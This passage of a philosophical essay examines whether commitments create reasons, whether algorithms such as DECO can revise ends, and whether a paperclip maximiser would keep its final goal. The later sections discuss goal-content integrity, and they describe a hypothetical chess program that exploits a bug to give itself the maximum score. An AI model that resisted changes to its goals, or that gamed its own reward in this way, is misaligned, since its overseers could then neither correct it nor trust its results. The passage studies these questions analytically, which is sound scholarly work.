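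### Whether a commitment can create a reason

Chang doesn't think that Kate should simply pick. *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* gives another of her examples, in which you have to choose between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. You have looked into both, taken advice and thought hard, and you are practically certain that your reasons don't settle the matter. If you were choosing between chicken pot pie and roast squab for dinner, you would just pick one. With careers, people go on deliberating, and it seems right that they do. But it is hard to see what they are deliberating about if their reasons don't settle the matter.

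Chang answers that they are deciding what to make into a reason. Most reasons do not depend on your will, and she calls these given reasons. When given reasons do not settle a choice, you can create a further reason by committing yourself. For example, you might take the thrill of the big top, or your secret delight in wearing sequins, as your reason for joining the circus. Your commitment makes it a reason for you, though for nobody else, and you may then have most reason to join. Someone with the same given reasons could commit herself to philosophy and have most reason to do that.

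Chang compares making a commitment to giving a word a meaning. If I announce that by "corisplay" I mean the sound of leaves rustling in the wind, that is what I mean by it. But a commitment goes further, because the person puts herself behind it. She can also fail to commit, like someone from a long line of lawyers who drifts into the law.

If Chang is right, she has an answer to step 4, because the standard that settles Kate's choice would come from Kate herself when she chooses.

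Many philosophers think that nobody can create reasons like this. Their objection is known as the bootstrapping objection. In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) argues that forming an intention cannot create a reason, because otherwise a decision could make an unjustified action mandatory. G. A. Cohen similarly objected to Korsgaard that if the will is the source of reasons, a Mafioso could give himself a reason to shoot his rival's kneecaps simply by willing one.

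Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, replies that commitments create reasons only where given reasons do not settle the choice, and can never reverse what the given reasons favour. The Mafioso has most reason not to shoot, whatever he wills. Likewise, Kate's commitment can give her most reason to become a surgeon only if surgery was already a reasonable choice.

This blocks the worst results but keeps the power that critics find mysterious. Chang accepts that the Mafioso might have more reason to shoot than he had before. She also suggests that a woman who has committed herself to a violent husband has less reason to leave him than she otherwise would, even if she still has most reason to leave. That is hard to believe. Someone who rejects it will suspect that the commitment explains why she stays without giving her any reason to stay.

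Chang also considers why someone should commit herself when she could toss a coin. One given reason is that it is good for people to have some control over what they have most reason to do. The Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) applies the idea to decisions about a child's medical treatment, where the options may be on a par. By making an active choice, people acknowledge how much is at stake, including the child's suffering and the parents' rights. But Chang thinks it is misguided to ask why you should commit yourself to the circus and not to philosophy, just as it would be to ask what reason I had to choose the sound "corisplay". The circus had plenty in its favour, but nothing favours committing yourself to it over philosophy.

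Another weakness of her account is that it counts the thrill of the big top twice, once as a given reason and again as a created one. Yet she criticises the idea that simply willing an option could give someone most reason to choose it, because that would count the reasons for the option twice. She defends her own view by pointing out that an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object. This comparison is also weak, because physicists can measure those forces separately, and it is hard to think of a similar test for the two reasons.

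The puzzle about careers may also have a simpler solution. Chang notes that it takes more to know that you turned off the gas than to know that you turned off the lights. By the same standard, it should take a great deal to be sure that your reasons for two careers have run out, so someone who keeps deliberating may just be checking carefully. After someone chooses, ordinary reasons for the choice soon build up. If Kate simply picks surgery, she will learn skills she can't use elsewhere, and people will come to rely on her. Chang agrees that choices have such effects. These effects don't refute her view, but they explain much of how a choice made without decisive reasons can later have strong ones.

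### Whether a machine could do the same

Goodman thinks that parity limits what AI can decide. He argues that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so such a system cannot represent two options as on a par.

He also concludes that machines designed to learn what people value by watching their choices, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, can misread those choices. If Alice takes the apple pie, the machine will infer that she likes it at least as much as the sorbet, but she may have found them on a par and committed herself to the pie.

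Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends people for jobs and has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three plausible conditions cannot in general all hold at once. One is that predictions should be accurate for each group, so if the algorithm predicts that a certain share of the women will be good candidates, that share should turn out to be good. Goodman concludes that competing definitions of fairness are on a par, that somebody has to commit to one, and that only people can. He also calls leaving such a choice to a machine "unconscionable".

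The proof does not show that the definitions are on a par. Two conditions can conflict even when one matters more, as when a doctor accepts some false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

A computer can also compare options without reducing everything to one number. A program could give each job one score for money and another for interest, and count a job as better only if it scores higher on one and no lower on the other. Suppose banking scores 8 for money and 4 for interest, while art scores 3 and 9. Neither job is better. A raise takes banking to 9 and 4, which is better than before but still not better than art. This is the pattern in Chang's small-improvement argument. She could reply that the program only fails to rank the jobs, whereas options on a par are comparable. Still, the program does not treat the jobs as equal, as it would have to if Goodman's argument were right.

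The program still has to choose, and if it tosses a coin every time, it can end up with a worse job than it started with. It might swap the improved banking job for art and later swap art for the original banking job, and neither swap would look like a loss. A stored rule such as "if neither is better, take the money" avoids this, but then the programmer has decided that money comes first, and the program is only applying that decision.

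A third program might toss a coin once, record the result, and from then on give extra weight to whichever career came up. This comes much closer to what Schmidtz recommends to Kate, who picks surgery and hopes to grow into it. The programmer decided that the program would stick to its choices, but Kate didn't choose to be someone who grows into hers either. An important difference, though one unrelated to parity, is that Kate comes to care about surgery, while nothing in the description suggests that the program cares about anything.

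For Chang, even the third program does not do what Kate does when she commits herself, because a coin settles the program's choice rather than an act of will. Yet on Chang's account no reason guides Kate towards one commitment over the other, and afterwards both she and the program act consistently on what they have settled, so the difference has to lie in what an act of will is. Chang leaves open whether agency is ultimately just the working of a person's beliefs, desires and other mental states. If it is, a machine with the right states might be able to commit itself. Otherwise, machines may be unable to do so, but Goodman would need an argument about the will to show it.

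## Whether an algorithm can settle ends: a vague goal and a goal-weighing program

Kate had to find an end to pursue, but a doctor at work already has one. Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor does not deliberate whether to heal, nor an orator whether to convince, nor a statesman whether to produce law and order.

Suppose a doctor has an 85-year-old patient with a weak heart. One drug would probably give her two more years but make her too dizzy to work in her garden. Another would give her perhaps one year and leave her steady on her feet. The doctor wants to make her as well as he can, and he knows what each drug does, but he can't choose until he has decided what being well means for her.

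### Deciding what an end amounts to

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai titled a paper *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1961–2), contradicting Aristotle's remark. According to Thagard and Millgram's *Inference to the Best Plan* (1995), Kolnai noticed that people have many ends, some of which clash, and thought that a picture of fixed ends and chosen means left out most of how they deal with them. Thagard and Millgram add that people sometimes look for an end to suit the means they have. For example, someone who already runs every day may decide to run a marathon to give her running a purpose.

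Other philosophers think that Aristotle never meant to deny this. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is literally "things towards the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that it covers two relations. A cloak is a means to keeping warm, because we know what warmth is before we think about cloaks. But something can also be "towards" an end by being part of it, as gardening may be part of what it is for the old woman to be well. Wiggins points out that Aristotle thinks choices reveal character better than actions do. That makes much more sense if choices show what a person takes the good life to be than if they show only which tools he prefers.

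Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, replies that this reading erases the distinction Aristotle was drawing. If deciding what counts as the end is deliberation about things towards the end, then "deliberation about the end" has no meaning. She thinks Aristotle meant literally that we do not deliberate about ends. For him, deliberation concerns only what is in our power to do, and our ends are not in our power, because they come from nature, which for human beings includes language and politics. When he inquires into happiness, he uses verbs such as "consider", "examine" and "define", but never "deliberate". On Cammack's reading, our ends are causally given, but we can still reason about them. Both sides accept that the doctor can do this kind of thinking, but they disagree about whether to call it deliberation.

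An engineering project shows how much of this thinking an end may need. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the firm Matra spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system in which a passenger would sit down, enter a destination and read the newspaper until she arrived. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) imagines a commuter who hears this description and says we should build it. He writes that the right answer is "build what?" Nobody could yet ask a supplier to bid on a part, because nobody had finished deciding what they wanted.

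This complicates the first step of the argument, that means-end reasoning takes an end as input. When an end is as vague as Aramis or health, means-end reasoning can hardly start until some other thinking has made the end more definite. Fehige could reply, as he does about Richardson's politician, that this thinking only uncovers what people wanted all along. That is plausible for the patient, who may know very well how much her garden matters to her, but less so for Aramis, since the officials who liked the idea may have had no wishes about most of what remained to be decided.

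### Making ends fit together

If the doctor may decide what health amounts to, he could decide badly. He might choose the longest possible life because it is the easiest thing to measure. Henry Richardson argues that people should specify an end in whichever way makes all their ends fit together best, a view he first worked out in his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). The doctor also wants to respect his patient's wishes, be honest with her and avoid causing needless suffering. "As steady and independent as her heart allows" may fit these ends better than "alive for as long as possible". Richardson adds that the doctor needs training in seeing what is relevant in a situation, or he may not notice that the garden matters.

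Fit must mean more than the absence of conflict, or too many specifications would pass. A man who wants to collect stamps and learn Welsh has ends that don't conflict, but neither supports the other. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that philosophers have overlooked this difference by treating attitudes as coherent whenever they are not incoherent. They hold that coherence requires attitudes to support one another. Without a similar requirement, Richardson's method can't favor one specification of health over another when neither creates a conflict.

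Fitting ends together sometimes changes them more drastically. Garver's review of Richardson's book, *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, describes someone who starts out asking how to become a doctor, learns what the training and the work involve, finds that law school looks better and better, and gives up her original end.

The chapter *Practical coherence* (1994) describes justification as connecting judgements from all parts of one's thinking, so the support for a specification doesn't have to come from a very general principle. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that rational choice needs a common measure of value and a few very general axioms. Richardson objects that some of our firmest judgements are about particular cases. The doctor, for example, may be surer that he shouldn't lie to this woman about her heart than he is of any theory of medical ethics.

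He also holds that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own". Suppose the doctor reasons that he should heal the sick, that this operation would heal the woman, and that he should therefore operate. The conclusion follows strictly only if "heal the sick" applies to every possible act without exception. In *Specifying ends* (1994), Richardson denies that the ends we start with need to have this form. If the woman has refused the operation, the doctor should not operate, and he did not have to list refusal as an exception beforehand. The step from the end to the action needs support from his other ends and norms, and adding another end or norm can overturn it. In *Practical reasoning* (1994), Richardson allows that the word "ought" gives such reasoning some logical structure.

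This does not rule out an algorithm for ends, because an algorithm does not have to be a logic. The rules of chess don't imply which move to make, but chess programs choose moves by scoring positions. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, agrees that deontic logic, the logic of obligation, covers only a small part of practical reasoning, but he treats the rest as a challenge for logicians and surveys the tools they have for it. Richardson's own test of fit depends on how well a whole set of ends coheres, and a program can score that too.

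### A program that weighs goals

Elijah Millgram and Paul Thagard wrote a goal-weighing program called DECO in the mid-1990s. Their 1995 paper includes a joke about Howard, a decision theorist who can't decide whether to accept a job at Harvard. When a friend suggests that he work out the expected utilities, Howard replies, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious."

They propose that Howard look for the most coherent plan, and they give six principles for identifying it. Under the principle of facilitation, an action coheres with a goal it helps to achieve, and actions that are needed together cohere with one another. These links weaken as the number of actions grows, which favours simple plans. Under the principle of incompatibility, two items are strongly incoherent if nobody could have both, and weakly incoherent if having both is difficult, as with a comfortable life and an exciting one. The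 principle of symmetry means that these relations run in both directions. The principle of judgement lets beliefs about the facts affect these relations. For example, Howard may expect to be happier at a more elite university until he finds that the people he knows at the most elite places are no happier than the rest.

Under the principle of goal priority, some goals are desirable for reasons unrelated to coherence. Thagard and Millgram mention biological needs, indoctrination and comparison with other people as possible sources. Under the final principle, decision, people choose by assessing the coherence of the whole set of actions and goals, so they evaluate their goals along with their actions.

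In DECO every action and every goal is a unit in a small network. Supporting links make two units raise each other's activation, and conflicts make them lower it. A unit that is always active feeds activation to the goals that have priority. The program updates all the units together until they settle, usually within a hundred rounds. It accepts the actions and goals whose activation ends above zero and rejects those whose activation ends below it. In Howard's case, Thagard and Millgram gave priority to scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own. DECO accepted the move to Harvard, and his comfort ended with much lower activation than his other goals. When they also gave priority to his comfort and his family's, the result was that he should stay where he was.

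Thagard and Millgram can also use coherence to handle Schmidtz's circle of survival and career. All the links are symmetrical and the program updates them together, so nothing has to come first.

In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) restate the idea without the network. Each link or conflict is a constraint with a weight. The task is to sort the items into accepted and rejected so that the total weight of the satisfied constraints, $W$, is as high as possible. A supporting link is satisfied if both items are accepted or both are rejected, and a conflict is satisfied if exactly one is accepted. A priority works like a link to something that is always accepted, so it is satisfied if the goal is accepted.

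Suppose that a young doctor has to choose between a research post and a clinic post, and has two goals, making a discovery and helping patients. These are the weights:

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| Research post supports discovery | 3 |
| Clinic post supports helping patients | 2 |
| Research post supports helping patients | 1 |
| The two posts conflict | 4 |
| Priority of helping patients | 2 |
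| Priority of discovery | 2 |

There are sixteen ways to accept or reject the four items. If she accepts the research post and both goals, and rejects the clinic, she gets 3 and 1 for the links from research, 4 for the conflict, and 2 for each priority:

$$W = 3 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12$$

She loses only the 2 for the link between the clinic and patients, and no other combination does as well. Now suppose that discovery has no priority of its own. The same plan falls to 10. If she takes the clinic post for the sake of her patients and drops discovery, she gets 3 because she has rejected both research and discovery, 2 for the clinic's link to patients, 4 for the conflict and 2 for the priority of patients:

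$$W = 3 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11$$

This is now the best plan. The table compares the leading combinations:

| She accepts | Discovery has priority 2 | Discovery has priority 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Research, discovery, patients | 12 | 10 |
| Clinic, patients | 11 | 11 |
| Research, discovery | 11 | 9 |
| Clinic, discovery, patients | 10 | 8 |
| Both posts, both goals | 10 | 8 |

The switch comes when the priority of discovery passes 1, so at 1.1 she should become a researcher, while at 0.9 she should work in the clinic and stop caring about discovery. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) raises this problem for coherence theories generally, since a person who always follows the most coherent plan may never finish anything if small changes in circumstances can overturn it. The dissertation recommends flexibility early in planning and some reluctance to change plans later,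 which is close to Schmidtz's advice to Kate.

The result depends on the scoring rule as well as the weights. When discovery has no priority, the clinic plan gets 3 of its 11 points because the doctor has given up both discovery and the research post. Giving up a goal one can no longer reach is often sensible, but the rule also gives people points for no longer wanting whatever they can't get. If a supporting link counted only when she accepted both items, the research plan with both goals would score 10 and the clinic plan with only the patients goal would score 8, so she would keep discovery even though it had no priority.

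### Revising ends and justifying the standard

The argument that no algorithm can settle which ends are rational runs together three claims:

1. No procedure can revise ends.
2. No procedure can revise ends without a standard.
3. No procedure can show that its standard is the right one.

The example refutes the claim that no procedure can revise ends. An instrumentalist could object that a discovery with no priority was only an instrumental end, which everyone agrees means-end reasoning can drop. But if the discovery has a priority of 0.5, the clinic plan still wins, by 11 to 10.5, and the program drops a goal that had something in its favour apart from the other goals. Thagard and Millgram say that even goals with priority can be rejected. A later paper, *Adaptive decision making in agent-based simulation* (2014), builds on deliberative coherence to let simulated agents adopt and reject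 goals.

One might object that the program's real goal is a high score, which it never revises. This seems partly right. The score plays the same role as cost did in Simon's factory, so step 4 of the argument, that a standard of selection acts as a further end, describes this program fairly well. But the program also evaluates goals such as discovery and patients, which the factory procedure could not do. If only the highest standard a procedure uses counts as an end, then no procedure revises its ends, but only because the objector has redefined "ends".

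No procedure can revise ends without a standard, at least if even a coin toss counts as one. In the coherence model, the standard has to contain more than links and conflicts, because these alone can't favour a plan over its opposite. Suppose both priorities are 0 and the doctor reverses a plan, accepting whatever she rejected and rejecting whatever she accepted. The score depends only on whether linked items are on the same side and conflicting items are on opposite sides, and the reversal changes neither. For example, the clinic with patients and research with discovery are exact opposites, and both score 9. In DECO, the priorities break the tie.

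But this claim leaves open where the standard must come from. Somebody has to supply the items, links, weights and priorities before DECO can choose anything, and DECO can't revise the weights. A programmer could add a second program that adjusted them based on experience. That program would need its own standard, but it might take that standard from what happens to the doctor rather than from the programmer's opinion of research.

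Only the remaining claim, that no procedure can show its standard to be the right one, causes real trouble. Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish between treating favoured items as self-justified and giving them only a head start, which they can lose if they fit badly with everything else. DECO gives its priority goals a head start. ECHO, the program on which Thagard and Millgram modelled DECO, does the same for the results of observation and experiment when it compares scientific theories. Thagard and Verbeurgt can explain why observations deserve a head start. The world partly causes them, so a theory that fits them has some chance of being true.

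They admit that the problem is more serious for ethical judgements, because it is hard to say what plays the part of observation when the question is whether discovery matters. This may be the difference between beliefs and ends that was missing from Simon's regress. Parfit would point to our knowledge of what agony is like. Fehige would set the priorities by what the doctor wants on calm reflection, and a program could in principle be right or wrong about that. Each of them tells the programmer what to look for, but the program cannot choose between their answers by adding up weights that already assume one of them.

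A procedure could test its standard for coherence, but passing would show little, because a rival standard might pass its own test too.

People are no better placed in this respect. Teachers and patients trained the doctor's eye, and he could not prove that they trained it well without relying on judgements they helped to form. Richardson accepts that nothing forces deliberation to end at a particular place, and says it ends when "the sovereign deliberator", the person doing the thinking, declares it closed. He may be right that stopping there is reasonable, but stopping does not show that the person's standard is correct.

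People do have an advantage over DECO in finding things to weigh. Thagard and Millgram describe an academic who feels torn between teaching and research until she thinks of writing a book based on one of her courses, which would serve both. DECO can show that the book would make her goals more coherent, but only after someone has typed it in. Thagard and Millgram say that the program does not explain where new goals come from. DECO could likewise choose between "the longest possible life" and "steady on her feet" as specifications of health if someone supplied both, but the doctor had to think of them. A better program might narrow this large gap, but that would not make it any easier to prove that a standard is right.

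### Hard to compute, but not undecidable

"No algorithm can settle which ends are rational" sounds like a theorem of Alan Turing's. In 1936 Turing proved that there are exact questions that no algorithm can answer in every case. The best-known version concerns whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If someone had a checker that always got this right, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right.

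Turing's question has a correct answer for every program, and he proved that no single method finds them all. The argument about ends contains no such proof. Hume and Parfit disagree about whether there is a correct answer about the doctor's ends, and about what would make it correct. Until someone defines "rational end" precisely enough to determine which answers are correct, no one can prove the question decidable or undecidable. Anyone who thinks that parity limits algorithms, or that living things can do what no computation can, needs separate premises to show it.

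If we define rational ends precisely, as the ones in the highest-scoring plan, an algorithm can always find them by trying every combination and keeping the best. But the number of combinations doubles with each new item, so four items give 16 and a hundred give about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists think no such methods exist.

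So anyone with many ends has to use shortcuts, and these can change the result. One shortcut takes the items one at a time and puts each on whichever side adds more to the score so far. With her original weights, if the young doctor considers patients, the clinic, research and discovery in that order, she ends up in the clinic without discovery, with a score of 11. If she considers patients, discovery, research and then the clinic, she gets the best plan, which scores 12. Once she has settled on the clinic, no single change improves her score, so she could easily conclude that she had chosen correctly. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention and memory may often reason like this. They also describe a better method that guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the highest possible score. But 11 out of 12 is nearly 92 per cent, so the doctor could still drop the wrong goal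 within this guarantee.

Turing's result implies that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever change one of its goals. We could write a program that changes its goal only if some other program stops, so predicting the change would require knowing whether the other program stops. This is a limit on predicting what programs will do, and it exists only because some programs can change their goals.

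## Whether a machine would change its final goal: the paperclip maximiser

A program that can change its goal may have no reason to. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003. Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual version, it becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything, and turns all the material it can reach into paperclips. It uses people as raw material too, though it doesn't hate them.

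In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that such a machine is possible by defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also thinks that a machine whose final goal was to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human values.

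With intelligence defined this way, the thesis is hard to deny, because an agent can be as skilled at pursuing a silly goal as a sensible one. Parfit can accept this too, since Bostrom says only that the man who ignores future Tuesdays could be excellent at planning, and takes no position on whether he is irrational. But the thesis does not imply that a machine with a silly goal would keep it. Bostrom argues for that separately.

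### Why it would keep its goal

Suppose the machine can rewrite its own code and considers swapping its goal for that of making stamps. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 100 paperclips. If it switches, it expects to make 5, because it will spend nearly all its time on stamps. It still wants paperclips when it makes the decision, so it compares the options by counting paperclips:

$$E(\text{clips} \mid \text{keep}) = 100 \;>\; E(\text{clips} \mid \text{switch}) = 5$$

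The machine therefore keeps its goal. Switching might produce a thousand stamps, but the machine compares its options only by the number of paperclips they would produce. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and applies the term only to final goals. The machine would give up an instrumental goal, such as mining iron, if it found a better way to get paperclips.

The paperclip goal is less firmly fixed than the cost function in Simon's factory, which no step of the procedure could rewrite. The machine could rewrite its goal but keeps it only because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips, and it would switch if that produced more.

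In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes a case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its final goal. A more powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because it works out that this will lead to more paperclips.

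From then on the machine wants to preserve ecosystems, but it chose that goal on the basis of its old one. Similarly, Kate chose surgery for one reason and came to pursue it for another. Häggström notes that the result depends on how the machine makes decisions. Under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, it should give in. Under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial, it apparently should not. Supporters of that theory designed it partly to protect agents from blackmail.

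Bostrom lists some less dramatic exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it. It might change a goal because others care about what its goals are. It might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. Bostrom adds the human example of someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

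In each of his machine cases, something the agent already wants favours the change. So the argument shows only that a rational machine changes its final goal when its present goals favour doing so, not that it never changes it. These cases fit step 4 of the main argument, that a standard of selection acts as a further end, better than any of the human cases did. The machine had to have the paperclip goal before it could choose a new one, and it used the paperclip goal as the standard both for choosing the new goal and for deciding to give up the old one.

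### Three ways to score a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved which kinds of agent keep their goals. In their model, each action has two parts: what the agent does in the world, and which utility function it will have at the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for less by a factor $\gamma$. The agents differ in how they add up the future:

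- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but does not foresee that a new one would change its behaviour.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it does foresee the change in its behaviour.

For example, suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a machine gets 0.5 for each step in which it makes paperclips. If it makes them forever, its total is $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. It could instead switch to a utility function that gives every situation a score of 1. It would then have no reason to make paperclips, so suppose that it makes none after the present step.

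| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to give itself the maximum score whatever happens on the board. A realistic chess program would not exploit the bug, because doing so would make its future self win fewer games. They prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will only make changes that leave it doing equally well by its original utility function, such as rewriting its code to run faster. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent would modify itself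 only when it expected a definite gain. The later proof does not need this assumption.

The theorem assumes that the world does not react to changes in the agent's goal. Häggström's example breaks this assumption, because the captor can read the machine's code and rewards the machine for changing its goal, so the example is consistent with the theorem.

The theorem also shows less about rational agents in general than it may seem to. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well as measured by the original utility function, since that is what they maximise. A hedonistic agent maximises something else just as competently. Saying that its real final goal was always a high score would only redefine "final goal", as in DECO's case.

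### What counts as a paperclip

These calculations assume that the machine knows what a paperclip is. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy they would snap at once, or clips in a computer simulation. He also asks whether an object still counts as a paperclip if it could never clip paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might want to clip it, into more such objects. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason to leave us and our paper alone.

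The machine can't choose a definition of "paperclip" by calculating which one leads to more paperclips, because the total depends on what it counts as a paperclip. It is like the doctor who wanted to make his patient well but had not decided what being well meant for her.

Petersen presents the problem as a dilemma, which he names after Hume. If the machine corrects its final goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. He proposes overall coherence as the standard, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. DECO showed why this can't be the whole answer, since coherence alone could not favour a plan over its opposite. In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen accepts that coherence has to work on goals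 the system already has.

Petersen also thinks the search for coherence might make the machine ethical. Software can copy and alter itself, so it would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its project. It would likewise see its human designers as earlier stages of the same project, and would consult their intentions to find out what its goal meant. Their goals are connected to other people's, so it would eventually take everyone's goals into account. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

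Even that may be generous, because the machine must also care what its designers meant by "paperclip". Their intentions are good evidence of what they meant, but a girl can know exactly why her parents want her to practise the piano and still not want to. Petersen also concedes that his argument may not apply to a precisely specified goal, such as making objects of a certain alloy, shape and range of sizes.

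In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig makes two main replies to the argument for goal preservation. The first is that even a precise goal is open to reinterpretation. We define technical terms by means of other terms, as when we define a metre using light, a vacuum and a second, and the whole vocabulary rests on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose we inherited an instruction to conserve phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. Nobody could carry it out as it was originally meant, and we could only guess what its writers would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Totschnig concludes that nobody can predict what a learning machine will make of its goal, even if the wording never changes. For practical purposes, he says, the machine would be determining its own goal.

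The problem was already familiar in AI research. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it needs a new way to tell whether it has succeeded.

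He also tried out a solution on a much simpler case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. de Blanc had a program search for the translation between the two models that best preserved their predictions about what the agent would see and where its moves would take it. The best translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It treated the new middle position as about equally likely to be either of the old middle positions. The agent can then score a new position $s$ by its old utility function:

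$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Here $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the new position $s$ corresponds to the old position $s'$. The right-hand end scores 1 and every other position scores 0, which is the natural result. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and applying it to a large model of the world would take far too much computation.

De Blanc's corridor example supports Totschnig's point that a goal cannot determine its own translation. But the agent did not determine the translation either, because de Blanc supplied the rule for it. Whether reinterpreting a goal amounts to choosing it depends on where such rules come from. Bostrom also allows that an agent may restate its goal when its picture of the world changes, so Totschnig's reply qualifies his argument without refuting it. Reinterpreting its goal would not necessarily make a machine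 safe either, since it could change its view on whether staples count as paperclips and still be dangerous.

### Whether a goal needs a ground

Totschnig's other reply is about whether the machine would consider its goal valid. He first mentions two objections to goal preservation that he finds plausible but inconclusive. One is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. The other is that the ability to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Defenders of goal preservation can answer that people are muddled and never had a single final goal, and that we shouldn't assume machines will think as we do.

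*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats the lack of a single utility function as a strength. It argues that evolved agents lack one because many separate mechanisms in the body carry their values, and that a truly intelligent machine would have to be similarly flexible. If so, the machine would not decide whether to keep its goal by consulting a single number. However, the paperclip maximiser is already flexible about its means, and a further argument would be needed to show that intelligence also requires flexibility about final goals.

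Totschnig's own argument starts from the idea that a general intelligence would understand itself as well as the rest of the world, and so would know what goals are. He holds that a goal has authority only because of some value or principle it is supposed to serve, and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". On his view, a machine that knew this would ask what the paperclips were for, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. A self-driving car can't do this, because it learns only about traffic.

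Philosophers have looked for the source of values in the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual will. Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal whichever of these is the true source, though he does not claim to know which values it would recognise. He concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we cannot hope to control a machine as intelligent as ourselves by giving it the right goal.

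The weak point is the step from understanding what a ground is to wanting one. An atheist lawyer may know exactly what makes a marriage valid under Catholic Church law without wanting such a marriage. Similarly, a machine might understand that people expect goals to serve some value, notice that its own goal serves none, and carry on making paperclips. Totschnig could reply that the lawyer can opt out of church law, whereas any agent with goals is subject to the standards for goals. Herman says something similar about the will, and the same objection applies, since an agent may not care that it falls short of a standard, even one it cannot escape.

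A chain of grounds also has to end somewhere. If some values need no further ground, the machine might treat the existence of paperclips as one of them. It would then have a ground for its goal, though not one that we would accept. An objectivist or a Kantian could say that the machine was mistaken. But if values come from the individual will, and the machine's will is to make paperclips, it is hard to see why looking for a ground would lead it to a different goal.

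Totschnig's argument does work for a machine that already wants its goals to be justified. Some people lose interest in their work once they decide that it is pointless, and a machine could share that disposition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* says that the values of language models come mostly from the people who wrote their training texts, so a concern for justification might come from them too. Experiments would be needed to find out whether existing models have this concern. If they do, they got it from training, and not just from understanding what a justification is. This is compatible with Totschnig's official thesis, which is only that we cannot rule out a machine changing its final goal. But it does not support his stronger conclusion that fear of a paperclip maximiser is unfounded.

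### Two notions of intelligence

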